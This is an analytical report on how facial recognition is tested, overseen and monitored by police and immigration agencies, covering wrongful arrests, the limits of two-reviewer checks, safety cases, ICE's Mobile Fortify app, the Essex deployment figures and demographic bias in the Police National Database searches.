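The whole case rested on Woodruff's resemblance to the woman in the video, even though the software, the police and the victim seemed to confirm one another. Asking the victim whether the carjacker was pregnant would have helped police more than another comparison of faces. A test of the software alone would have recorded one false match but not what police did with it.

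Britain has had similar cases. Thames Valley Police's software matched Alvi Choudhury to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, and officers arrested him at home in Southampton, 100 miles away. He said he had never been to Milton Keynes. Police held him for nine hours, according to Big Brother Watch.

Investigators can avoid such mistakes by looking for evidence unrelated to the suspect's face. In Police1's *Your agency has the technology. Can you explain how it’s being used?*, Mike Ricupero, a former New York police commander, describes a checklist for finding out whether the person was in prison, in hospital or abroad at the time. A 2026 law in Indiana forbids police to hold a line-up for a suspect identified through facial recognition unless they have other evidence against them. The law addresses the weakness in Woodruff's case, though its effect will depend on how much other evidence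 the courts require.

A human check works only if officers are willing to overrule the software. A report by privacy groups alleges that ICE officials treated a match on the Mobile Fortify app as definitive and could disregard a birth certificate showing US citizenship, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*.

### Why two reviewers catch less than expected

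Suppose a reviewer accepts 30 out of 100 wrong alerts. A second reviewer who is equally good and makes mistakes independently would accept 30% of those 30, so nine wrong alerts would get past both. An agency might conclude that its double check stops 91% of wrong alerts.

But reviewers tend to be fooled by the same faces. Suppose half the wrong alerts are close lookalikes, which each reviewer accepts 50% of the time, and the other half are easier pairs, which each accepts 10% of the time. Each reviewer still accepts 30% overall. Even if two reviewers work separately, both accept 25% of the close lookalikes and 1% of the easier pairs, or 13 of every 100 wrong alerts.

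Now suppose the second reviewer knows that the first accepted the pair, and this raises the second reviewer's acceptance rates to 70% for close lookalikes and 30% for easier pairs. Both reviewers then accept 35% of the close lookalikes and 3% of the easier pairs, or 19 out of 100 pairs overall.

| Arrangement | Wrong alerts that get through, out of 100 | Errors the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
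| One reviewer | 30 | – |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 9 | 21 |
| Two separate reviewers whom the same faces fool | 13 | 17 |
| The second also knows the first's answer | 19 | 11 |
| The second always agrees | 30 | 0 |

More generally, if each reviewer accepts a share *m* of wrong alerts and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

Share that both accept = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

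With *m* at 30%, a correlation of zero gives 9%, 0.5 gives 19.5% and 1 gives 30%. The correlation will be higher if both officers struggle with the same ethnic group, so the second check may give the least protection to the group that most needs it.

Hiding the first answer solves only part of the problem. At Holyhead, the immigration officer sees only the pairs that the police officer has accepted, and so always knows the first officer's answer. The Home Office could fix this by sending every alert to both officers. To reduce the remaining overlap between their checks, the second officer could check something other than the face, such as travel records.

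A second reviewer also rejects some correct alerts. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them and both must accept an alert before anyone acts, the pair will reject up to 19% of correct alerts.

### A test of the whole team

An agency can test how well its own officers do by planting alerts for which it knows the right answer. It needs pictures of consenting volunteers for this. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a test built from the passport photographs of 17,607 Australians who had agreed to their use in research.

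Testers create the correct alerts by pairing two photographs of the same volunteer taken some years apart. They create the incorrect ones by removing a volunteer's pictures from the database, searching for that person and keeping the lookalikes that score above the normal threshold, because random strangers would be much too easy to tell apart. Officers then judge the alerts on their usual equipment, without knowing which are correct.

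The testers randomly vary whether officers can see the software's score, whether they have unlimited time or only ten seconds, and whether the second reviewer knows the first one's answer. No officer should see the same pair twice.

For retrospective searches, the test should continue after the face comparison. The testers give an investigator the lead and a mock case file in which they have hidden evidence that clears the suspect, such as a time card or a hospital record. They note whether the investigator finds it before asking for an arrest.

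| Measure | Calculation | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | Wrong alerts rejected ÷ all wrong alerts | How many errors officers catch |
| Wrong overrides | Correct alerts rejected ÷ all correct alerts | How many wanted people officers lose |
| Agreement | Alerts on which both reviewers give the same answer ÷ all alerts | How often the second review makes a difference |
| Shared errors | Wrong alerts that both reviewers accept ÷ all wrong alerts | How much the second review adds |
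| Final error | Wrong alerts that lead to a simulated stop or arrest ÷ all wrong alerts | How much harm the whole process would let through |

Agencies shouldn't judge a two-reviewer check by its agreement rate alone, because two reviewers who accept everything agree 100% of the time. The overall override rate is also hard to interpret. An officer who rejects 5% of alerts may be catching every error or rejecting correct matches.

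Suppose officers reject 140 of 200 wrong alerts when the score is hidden, 110 when they can see it, and 90 when they can see it and have only ten seconds. Showing the score lowers the share of wrong alerts they catch from 70% to 55%, and adding the time limit lowers it to 45%. The agency could hide the score until officers have decided and give them more time. If it can't do that in a live operation, it should use 45% when it estimates how many people officers will stop by mistake. It should also report results separately by ethnic group and sex.

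A test in which half the alerts are wrong will probably overstate how well officers catch errors, because they will expect them. In daily work, wrong alerts may be so rare that officers stop looking for them. The agency should therefore plant a few wrong alerts among the real ones each month. In a live deployment, it can add a picture of someone who looks like a volunteer to the watchlist and have the volunteer walk past the camera. Officers should know that such tests happen but not when, and a supervisor must be ready to step in before they search or arrest the volunteer.

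## Deciding to deploy, and deciding again after a change

After testing a system, an agency still has to decide whether to use it. If software finds 89% of wanted people and officers catch half of its false alerts, the agency must decide whether that is good enough for a particular port, and what would change the answer. Alsayed (2026) argues in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that much of AI governance ends with reports and dashboards and doesn't specify what an agency must do when they reveal a problem. The complaint is fair, though Alsayed runs an assurance firm and so has an interest in the matter.

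Alsayed's remedies include an overall deployment score. Such a score could mislead, because a very low false alert rate might raise the score of a system whose hit rate nobody had measured. The nuclear, rail and defence industries instead use a written argument called a safety case.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a document that has to convince a sceptical reader that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators need safety cases to run their reactors, and the Ministry of Defence requires them for its aircraft, ships and weapons. Railway signalling suppliers write them under a European standard, EN 50129.

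Suppose a supplier **claims** that a railway signal will wrongly show green less than once in 100 million hours. That is about 11,000 years, so no test could run long enough to prove it. The supplier therefore needs an **argument**: two separate circuits check the track, each rarely fails, and the signal goes wrong only if both fail at once. The **evidence** is test results and failure records for each circuit. The argument also depends on **assumptions**, such as that a flood can't disable both circuits and that engineers inspect them every year. If the inspections stop, anyone can look up which claim depended on them.

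Finally, a named person accepts the remaining risk, and having to sign personally gives them a good reason to read the document first. In British military aviation, for example, senior officers called duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate.

### A safety case for a port

The Home Office has published enough about its trial at Holyhead to sketch a short safety case. The main claim would be that live facial recognition finds people returning in breach of deportation orders without troubling many other passengers. It would assume the current software and cameras, a threshold of 0.64 and watchlists of no more than about 6,500 images. The main claim is true only if three smaller claims hold (the limits are only illustrative).

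| Claim | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 passengers set off a false alert | 10,264 faces scanned, no incorrect alerts | Holds |
| Officers reject at least 90% of false alerts before anyone approaches a passenger | A written procedure that requires two officers to agree | Weak |
| The system finds at least 80% of the people on the watchlist who walk past | No published result | None |

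The evidence for the first claim is good. By the rule of three, the true rate of false alerts is probably below 1 in 3,400. This estimate allows for the software having scanned some regular passengers more than once.

The procedure behind the second claim sets out what officers should do, but doesn't show how well they do it. Both alerts in the trial were correct, so the officers never had to reject a false one. In an experiment elsewhere, passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. The Home Office could test the officers in the trial by planting 30 false alerts. If they rejected all 30, the claim would hold for alerts of similar difficulty.

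The Home Office may well have unpublished results for the third claim from seeding, its test with volunteers. A small test would be enough. If 15 different volunteers walked past and the system recognised them all, its hit rate for people like them would probably be above 80%, by the rule of three.

The official who signs off on the deployment shouldn't average the three judgements. The cameras rarely flag the wrong person, so it would be reasonable to approve a few more deployments to collect the missing evidence, but not to make the cameras permanent or tell ministers that they work. If the Home Office had measured hits but not false alerts, even a short deployment would be hard to justify, because passengers would bear the unknown risk.

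The approval should expire on a fixed date unless the official renews it. Otherwise a temporary deployment can continue for years because nobody has reviewed it.

### Arguing towards approval

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want approval, so they look for evidence that the system is safe and stop when they have enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this argument for years.

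The best-known British example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently written a safety case for the aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that BAE Systems had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, an independent adviser, was supposed to catch such problems but failed to.

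Supporters of safety cases reply that someone other than the writers must challenge each case. At a British nuclear site, people who didn't write the case assess it, and the national regulator can then question it or withhold permission. A reviewer of a facial recognition system should likewise try to show that each claim is false. The reviewer needs time, money, access to the raw results and a job that doesn't depend on the launch going ahead.

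Whoever makes the claims also needs to record the evidence against them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who research assurance, call reasons to doubt a claim "defeaters" and want each one written down with its resolution. At Holyhead, the two February arrests without an alert should be recorded beside the claim about the hit rate, because the cameras may have missed those people. If the Home Office finds another explanation, it should add that explanation and leave the original doubt in the file.

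These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, as QinetiQ's role shows. Still, a safety case has one clear advantage over a collection of test reports, which is that it shows where evidence is missing. The Holyhead table shows the missing hit rate as a gap beside a claim that somebody has to defend, while the Home Office's published results don't show that it is missing.

### What to demand from suppliers and partner agencies

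An agency can collect this evidence only if its supplier lets it. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually called M-25-22, requires US agencies to tell bidders when they expect a high-impact use, to test products before choosing one where practicable, and to write contracts that let them keep monitoring performance. Suppliers need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on its non-public data. Agencies must also avoid being locked in to one supplier, for instance by securing the right to move their data elsewhere.

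These rules cover contracts from solicitations issued since about October 2025, as well as later renewals, so many systems already in use have contracts without such terms. An agency that is negotiating a new contract should ask for at least four things:

- **Test access.** The agency and testers it appoints can run their own cases through the system before purchase and after each update.
- **Error logs.** For each search, the supplier records the time, software version, threshold, size of the watchlist and score, and the agency adds whether the match was correct.
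- **Version notices.** M-25-22 asks for notice before a supplier adds new AI features. The contract should specify that this includes retrained models and changed default settings, which a supplier might regard as routine maintenance.
- **Publication.** Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results. The agency should strike out any such term, because otherwise it could discover a serious fault and be unable to warn other buyers.

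Suppliers often refuse to reveal their code or model, but an agency can still test the system well. NIST tests facial recognition software without seeing the source code. An agency can assemble pictures of consenting volunteers, keep them secret from the supplier and submit them through the same interface officers use. The supplier should return a score for each comparison, because "match" or "no match" alone can't show what would happen at another threshold. If the pictures are too sensitive to send out, the supplier can install a sealed copy of the software on the agency's computers.

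The agency should also keep 1,000 pairs of pictures and run them through the software every week. If the scores change, the software has changed, even if the supplier sent no notice.

An agency that borrows a system from another agency needs the same access, but M-25-22 covers purchases, so it doesn't provide that access. The two agencies have to write their own agreement that covers access and states which of them must test the system for the borrower's purpose.

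### Changes that undermine old evidence

A change can invalidate a safety case if it makes the earlier tests misleading, even when the supplier calls the change minor and the system seems to be working normally.

| Change | Why the old results may not apply | A cheap first check |
|---|---|---|
| New software | A score of 0.64 may mean something different in the new version | Run saved footage with known answers through both versions |
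| New threshold | The balance between misses and false alerts moves | Recalculate both from stored scores, including those below the old threshold |
| Larger watchlist | Each passer-by has more chances to resemble somebody | Scale up the old rate, then test with a list of the new length |
| New place | The light, camera angles and crowd are different | Send volunteers past the new cameras |
| New purpose | The same mistake may do more harm, or harm different people | Set new limits, then see whether the old results meet them |

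If the Home Office made its Holyhead watchlists ten times as long, the upper bound on false alerts under NIST's model would rise from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 340. The one claim that held would then lack adequate support, even though the cameras, software and threshold had not changed.

An agency doesn't have to repeat its full assessment after every change. British nuclear operators grade each modification by how much harm it could do if they got it wrong, and give the riskiest ones the most scrutiny. After moving a camera by a metre, an agency might only need to test it by having volunteers walk past it for an hour. But if the agency accepts any update that lowers the hit rate by no more than three percentage points, five updates that each lower it by two points will all pass, and the hit rate will end up ten points lower. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the one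 it originally approved as well as with the previous one.

A new purpose is the easiest change to overlook, because engineers may not have to alter anything. ICE used Mobile Fortify for a new purpose, in a new place and probably with a far larger set of faces.

### Mobile Fortify

CBP developed its Traveler Verification Service to check people entering and leaving the United States. The service went through years of pilots, rulemaking and privacy review, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. US citizens could opt out. Immigration agents use the same service on the street through Mobile Fortify.

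The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, a timeline of documents and press reports, summarises the privacy screening form that DHS completed in February 2025. An agent photographs a person with an app, which sends the picture to CBP. If the face search finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search those instead. People can't decline, and DHS keeps the pictures for 15 years, even when they match nobody.

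The order of the two searches is a weakness. Fingerprints are more reliable, but the form describes them as a fallback for when the face search finds nobody. A wrong face match could therefore prevent the fingerprint check that would have exposed it.

#### What ICE had tested

Agents began using the app on 20 May 2025, according to *Mobile Fortify*, ICE's entry in DHS's January 2026 inventory. More than eight months later, testing before deployment, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, the fail-safe and the appeal process were all still "in progress". The entry's answer about operator training repeats its answer about monitoring, so it doesn't show whether agents had any training.

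Lawmakers had asked ICE whether and how it had tested the app before using it. MeriTalk points to the answer in the inventory, which says that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models". CBP owns and operates the models, and NEC supplies the technology to CBP. ICE has no contract with NEC.

The models may still have been tested. CBP had used them on travellers for years, and they may work very well at an airport. But software that checks passengers at a departure gate may need to search only a few hundred faces. tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article drawing on the Guardian's reporting, puts the app's database at about 200 million photographs. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app uses government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, though a single search may not cover them all.

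The Corsight software that Essex Police uses shows how much database size could matter. At its rate of about one false match per 106 million comparisons, a search for someone who wasn't in the database would return the wrong person about once in 250,000 searches if the database held the 420 passengers on a flight, and about 85% of the time if it held 200 million images. NEC's software is a different product and CBP may use a much stricter threshold, so these figures aren't an estimate for Mobile Fortify.

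DHS has prepared more carefully for other projects. Before trying out cameras for departing pedestrians at the Progreso border crossing in Texas, its science directorate built a replica of the site, and suppliers, including NEC, could install and test their equipment in the replica, according to ExecutiveGov. DHS could have built a mock street stop in the same way.

#### Two names for one woman

On 30 October 2025, ICE agents in Woodburn, Oregon, stopped a van and arrested a woman whom court papers call M-J-M-A-. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the judge's findings. Agents had followed the van because its registered owner was on a target list, but they hadn't confirmed who was driving. An officer photographed the woman with Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, which returned a "similar person", but the officer couldn't tell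 whether it was her. A second photo returned a different person. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that both names were wrong.

The agents were also using ELITE, the Palantir tool that DHS had exempted from full checks. One officer described it as a map of people with some connection to the immigration system, which could include naturalised citizens. The judge highlighted testimony that its leads were generally "not accurate". Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Since people rely more on software when they have to hurry, testing the app with unhurried staff would probably understate the errors in operations like this one.

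Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that an agent at the scene said the app "couldn't find" one of the other workers. That result may have been correct, if the man wasn't in the database. Three searches are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a match can be wrong, because the app matched one woman to two different people.

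#### What the government and its critics say

According to tportal, DHS says that Mobile Fortify is lawful, respects privacy and constitutional rights, uses a high match threshold and searches only limited immigration databases. In the inventory, DHS says that it lets agents identify people faster than they could by searching several separate systems. This is a real advantage, and a quick, correct match could also spare a citizen or lawful resident a long detention.

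But ICE has told lawmakers that a match is "definitive" and outweighs a birth certificate, 404 Media reports. The judge in Oregon thought that only fingerprints could make the woman's identity certain. DHS doesn't seem to have published the threshold or any error rate for street use, so outsiders can't check whether the threshold is high enough for so many images.

Critics object to the lack of checks as well as to the searches themselves. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) says ICE made no privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*, officials treated the shorter screening form as enough to launch and expand the app. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told the Guardian that ICE uses face recognition in the conditions that produce the most false matches.

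In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe an enforcement campaign in Minnesota in which agents used the app, and argue that the unequal effects of these tools often escape scrutiny. Nobody can say how unequal the app's errors are without results for each ethnic group, but ICE was responsible for finding out before it sent agents out with the app.

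The Illinois lawsuit alleges more than 100,000 uses of facial recognition in the field, including one on a 16-year-old who said he was a US citizen, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. If 1% of those searches had returned the wrong person, there would have been about 1,000 errors.

Under M-25-21, the agency has to produce evidence of the app's accuracy. The critics haven't shown that the app is usually wrong, but they don't have to. ICE and CBP could start by removing 300 volunteers' pictures from a test copy of the database, having agents photograph the volunteers outdoors, and counting how often the app returned a name. If it never did, the rate of wrong matches would probably be below 1%. They would then restore the pictures and count how often the app found the right person. Until these tests are done, agents should treat a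 face match as a lead and take fingerprints before relying on it.

#### The position after July 2026

Unless it received an exemption, ICE had until 3 April 2026 to finish the checks or stop using the app. It doesn't seem to have stopped. In June, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Biometric Update reported plans to give local police what is probably the same app. More than 1,000 forces could receive it. That would be another significant change, because local officers have different training from ICE's and meet different people.

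In July, DHS filled in most of the missing safeguard entries for its high-impact uses. FedScoop compared the new inventory with the old one but didn't mention Mobile Fortify, so its report isn't evidence that ICE completed the tests. Even a "yes" in every field would show only that ICE considers the work done, and an outsider would still need the test results to check.

Several lawsuits involve the app or ICE's wider collection of faces, though none is mainly about accuracy:

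- **Oregon.** In February 2026 the judge barred ICE from arresting people there without a warrant unless agents first assess whether each person is likely to escape. He also ordered the government to report on such arrests every 30 days. The order doesn't forbid the app. The government appealed in April, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.
- **Illinois.** The state and the city of Chicago argue that Congress never authorised this use of biometrics. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the judge heard argument in September and set 17 November for a ruling on the government's request to dismiss the case. As of 1 November, she had granted neither side a final victory.
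- **Maine.** Two residents brought a class action in February after agents allegedly scanned them as they watched arrests, as Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS’ use of facial recognition against protesters* reports. Court records show how ICE's data on a person can feed CBP's border screening, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.
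- **California.** In July, EPIC and three US citizens sued over the loss of trusted-traveller status soon after encounters with agents. One says that an agent greeted her by name and told her he had facial recognition. CBP denies retaliation, and no court has tested the claims, according to Biometric Update's *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry*.

The courts could restrict the app without ever learning how often it is wrong. A separate lawsuit seems more likely to reveal its error rate. *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, explains that the group is seeking ICE's records on how agents use the app. Those records should include any test results ICE has.

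## Monitoring in use and deciding when to pause

An agency approves a system after testing one software version in one setting. Performance can change afterwards, which engineers call drift, because cameras get dirty, suppliers update the software, or officers get used to clicking "accept". To notice drift, the agency needs records that let it compare performance from month to month. It also has to decide beforehand how bad the results must be for it to pause the system.

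### What to record

Monthly totals of alerts and arrests can show that something has changed but not why. For that, the agency needs a record of each alert (the entries here are invented):

| What to record | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Software release and camera settings | Whether errors began with an update |
| Threshold and watchlist | 55, with 1,950 images | How many false alerts to expect |
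| Input quality | Face 72 pixels wide, lit from behind | Whether poor pictures cause the errors |
| Alert | Score of 61 at 14:32 | Whether wrong matches score just above the threshold |
| Human decision | Operator accepted after nine seconds | Whether staff really compare the pictures |
| Outcome | Officer stopped the man and let him go | What the alert led to |
| Later correction | Fingerprints showed he was someone else | Whether a "correct" alert was wrong |

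The last row takes the most effort because an error may be discovered months later, in a police station or a court, and somebody must then correct the entry. Otherwise, an alert that led to a wrongful arrest stays in the statistics as a success. The agency should also count faces the software rejected as too small or blurred. If that number jumps, a camera has probably moved or lost focus.

The procedure that Essex Police (2026) published in April requires operators to log every alert and report any concerns about performance to the commander. Officers who stop someone must tell the operator what happened, and the commander must make sure an evaluation follows each deployment.

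Privacy rules limit how long the force can keep evidence. It deletes most personal data within 24 hours and most footage within 31 days, though it keeps the logs for longer. Quick deletion protects the thousands of people who walked past, but the footage may be gone if somebody complains after six weeks. A sensible compromise would be to immediately delete faces that set off no alert, and to keep both pictures from each alert under restricted access until the complaints period ends.

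Records of retrospective searches seem to be worse. Big Brother Watch reads the police inspectorate's November 2026 report as finding that forces don't record how they use the technology, so someone could become a suspect without a documented reason. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has told forces to log their use fully and check accuracy regularly.

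### Finding the misses

Since logs leave out misses, the agency also has to send through cases for which it knows the right answer.

Live facial recognition can be tested during a deployment with seeded walkers, volunteers on a test watchlist who walk past the camera. They should pass at different times of day, because a test at the start won't reveal problems that appear later, such as glare from the afternoon sun. If the operator doesn't know who the volunteers are, this also tests the staff. Suppose 20 volunteers pass, the software flags 14, the operator accepts 12 of those and officers reach nine. The software's hit rate is 70%, but the whole operation finds only 45% of the volunteers.

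Twenty walks are too few to detect a modest decline, because a measured rate of 70% could be wrong by about 20 percentage points either way. Ten days of twenty walks each, with different volunteers each day, would reduce that margin to about six points.

In covert tests, people try to beat the system, for instance by carrying a mock weapon or a false passport. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers knew the procedures and looked for weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how often screeners miss ordinary passengers' weapons. Covert tests are best for discovering how a system fails, but its failure rate is better tracked with seeded tests.

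Luggage screeners get a third kind of test, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener either marks the threat or clears the bag, and the software records a hit or a miss. A message then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. An airport can run thousands of these trials without using real weapons.

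The artificial images also help to keep screeners alert to real bombs, which appear in far fewer than 1% of scans. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Screeners may come to recognise the images used in threat image projection, so the airport has to keep adding new ones. If the computer inserts the threat after the detection software has examined the bag, the trial tests only the screener. Testing both the screener and the software requires inserting the threat earlier. Some trials should also include threats that the software is known to miss, because otherwise a screener who trusts every box the software draws and never looks elsewhere will get an excellent score.

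### No false matches in 353,000 faces

Monitoring results can be hard to interpret even when they look good. After resuming live facial recognition in April 2026, Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, according to a company announcement that Biometric Update reported. The system raised 173 alerts. Officers intervened 143 times and made 57 arrests, and the force reported no false matches.

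The National Physical Laboratory had forecast one false alert per 57,000 faces for short watchlists. At that rate, 353,000 faces should produce about 6.2. If false alerts are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing exactly *k* events when the expected number is *λ*:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

For no events this is simply e^(−λ), and e^(−6.2) is about 0.2%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. (Biometric Update's article quotes a rate of 1 in 5,700, but that is for a watchlist of 18,000, about nine times as long as the force's usual lists.)

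The latest result, no false alerts in 353,000 faces, could have occurred without better software, although Corsight did change its algorithm after the Cambridge study. The false alert rate was already far below the forecast before the pause, when the force counted four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces. The laboratory's rate would have produced about 45. At the force's own earlier rate, 353,000 faces would produce about 0.5 false alerts on average, and the chance of none would be 58%.

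The laboratory's false alert rate may be too high for Essex. It is based on seven false alerts set off by three people, and one woman apparently set off five of them. Without her, the rate would be about 1 in 200,000, so 1.8 false alerts would be expected in 353,000 faces, with a 17% chance of none. None of the White volunteers set off a false alert at this threshold, and a crowd in Essex probably contains a larger share of White people than the laboratory's sample did.

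Image quality could also affect the number of false alerts. The force now rejects watchlist pictures in which the face is under 100 pixels, and the software ignores more of the small faces in the crowd. Fewer false alerts could therefore mean that the cameras are capturing fewer usable faces, which the force could check only by using seeded walkers.

Finally, some errors may not have been recorded as errors. Thirty alerts led to no intervention. Under the force's procedure, the operator notifies an officer only after judging that the two pictures match, so the operator may have rejected some of these alerts. In other cases, officers may have lost the person in the crowd. If six of the 30 alerts were wrong, the laboratory's forecast would be almost exactly right. Eighty-six interventions ended without an arrest. Many of these matches were probably correct, because watchlists can include missing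 people and people on bail, but an officer who lets someone go without establishing their identity doesn't know whether the match was right.

The laboratory's reliance on three people is probably the main reason for the gap, since the gap existed long before the software changed. The force could easily test the last explanation by publishing what happened after each of the 30 alerts.

It should also explain why alerts rose from about 14 per 100,000 faces before the pause to 49 after it. A better hit rate can't explain the whole rise, since even an increase from 51% to 100% would only double the number of correct alerts. The force must also have changed its watchlists, its locations or how it counts faces. If the counting changed, error rates per face from before and after the pause aren't comparable.

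### How long a doubling could go unnoticed

A software update could double a system's false alert rate. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that agencies should treat monitoring as a statistical problem and estimate the risk that a system has broken a limit. When errors are rare, a Poisson calculation shows how long that estimate takes.

The agency could wait until it has scanned enough faces to expect ten false alerts at the normal rate, and investigate if it gets 16 or more. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of 16 or more is about 5%. If the rate has doubled, the chance is about 84%. With a much shorter wait, the agency would either investigate needlessly more often or miss more doublings.

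At one false alert per 57,000 faces, it would take 570,000 faces to produce ten false alerts. Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces in about four months, so a doubling of the false alert rate could go unnoticed for six months or more. At the force's own earlier rate of about one per 650,000, ten false alerts would take 6.5 million faces, or about six years of scanning at the same pace. If that rate then doubled, there would still be a 34% chance of no false alerts in the next 353,000 faces.

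An agency can notice a change in the false alert rate sooner by also counting scores just below the alert threshold. In the laboratory's test, lowering the Corsight threshold from 55 to 45 produced about seven times as many false alerts. If the software also recorded scores between 45 and 55, without showing them to officers or keeping the faces, the force could notice a change about seven times sooner. Some of those scores would belong to wanted people whom the system had narrowly missed, so a rise would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove a fault.

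Rare errors do less total harm. The doubling in Essex, for example, would add only ten false alerts in six years. Slow detection matters more when each error is serious or when most errors affect one group.

### Measuring the benefit

A system that makes almost no errors may still not be worth running. The table compares several deployments, using POST's figures for London's Metropolitan Police.

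| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests from alerts | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, before the pause | 2.6 million | 4 | 120 | 5 |
| Essex, from April 2026 | 353,000 | 0 | 57 | 16 |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | about 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 30 |
| London railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Holyhead, November 2025 | about 7,500 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

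British Transport Police tested live facial recognition at stations for six months. The 18 deployments cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). During the trial, officers at the stations made arrests for offences such as assault and carrying knives, and found people wanted by the courts. CNews reports that the software played no part in those arrests.

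The force replied that it had begun with a limited watchlist. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner who now works for a facial recognition company, said that success depends on the place, the time and who is on the list. Both points are reasonable and suggest that the trial tested the plan for using the software more than the software itself. In August the force extended the trial by four months and added London Underground stations.

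The system produced no correct alerts from 500,000 faces, so by the rule of three the true rate of correct alerts is probably below 1 in 167,000. Another four months at the same pace would therefore be expected to produce at most about two correct alerts, unless the force changed the list or found better locations. Before extending the trial, the force should have said what it would change and how few arrests would lead it to stop.

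The Holyhead port trial was much smaller. Its eight November deployments led to two interventions and one arrest, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*. One arrest is too few to establish a rate, since the same trial could easily have produced none or four by chance. The head of Border Force, Phil Douglas, told The Sun that the results showed live facial recognition could considerably reduce waits at the border. The published results don't support this, because they include no waiting times. Searching a crowd for people on a watchlist is also a different task from checking each traveller's passport.

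The Home Office had planned to collect anonymised demographic data only after a false match. That would have been of limited use, because calculating a group's error rate requires knowing how many people from the group walked past.

Arrest totals are a rough measure of benefit because a violent offender and someone who missed a court date count equally, and the totals don't show whether police would have found the person the next day anyway. Corsight says Essex officers couldn't have made the same 143 interventions with their earlier methods. A force could test such claims by listing 40 suitable days, drawing lots to choose 20 for the cameras, and sending the same number of officers out with printed photographs on the other 20. It would then compare arrests per officer-hour, weighted by the seriousness of the offence.

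### The Police National Database

Errors and benefits conflicted most sharply in the software that British police use for retrospective searches. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police search them about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office. Police have been able to use facial recognition on the database for more than a decade. In 2021 the Home Office upgraded the software, made by Cognitec. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the Home Office's tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false matches for women than for men.

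The Home Office then commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The laboratory's published report, from October 2025, shows how strongly these differences depend on the threshold. The last three columns give the share of searches that returned somebody when the right person wasn't in the test database of 180,000 images.

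| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, all searches | Wrong match, Black women | Wrong match, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

In a retrospective search, a wrong match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the CCTV picture. The two are usually of the same ethnic group and sex, so which groups are harmed also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory found that this can affect who appears in the results more than the software's bias does.

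The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change within weeks. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the following month, while Biometric Update, citing the inspectorate, puts both changes in November 2024.

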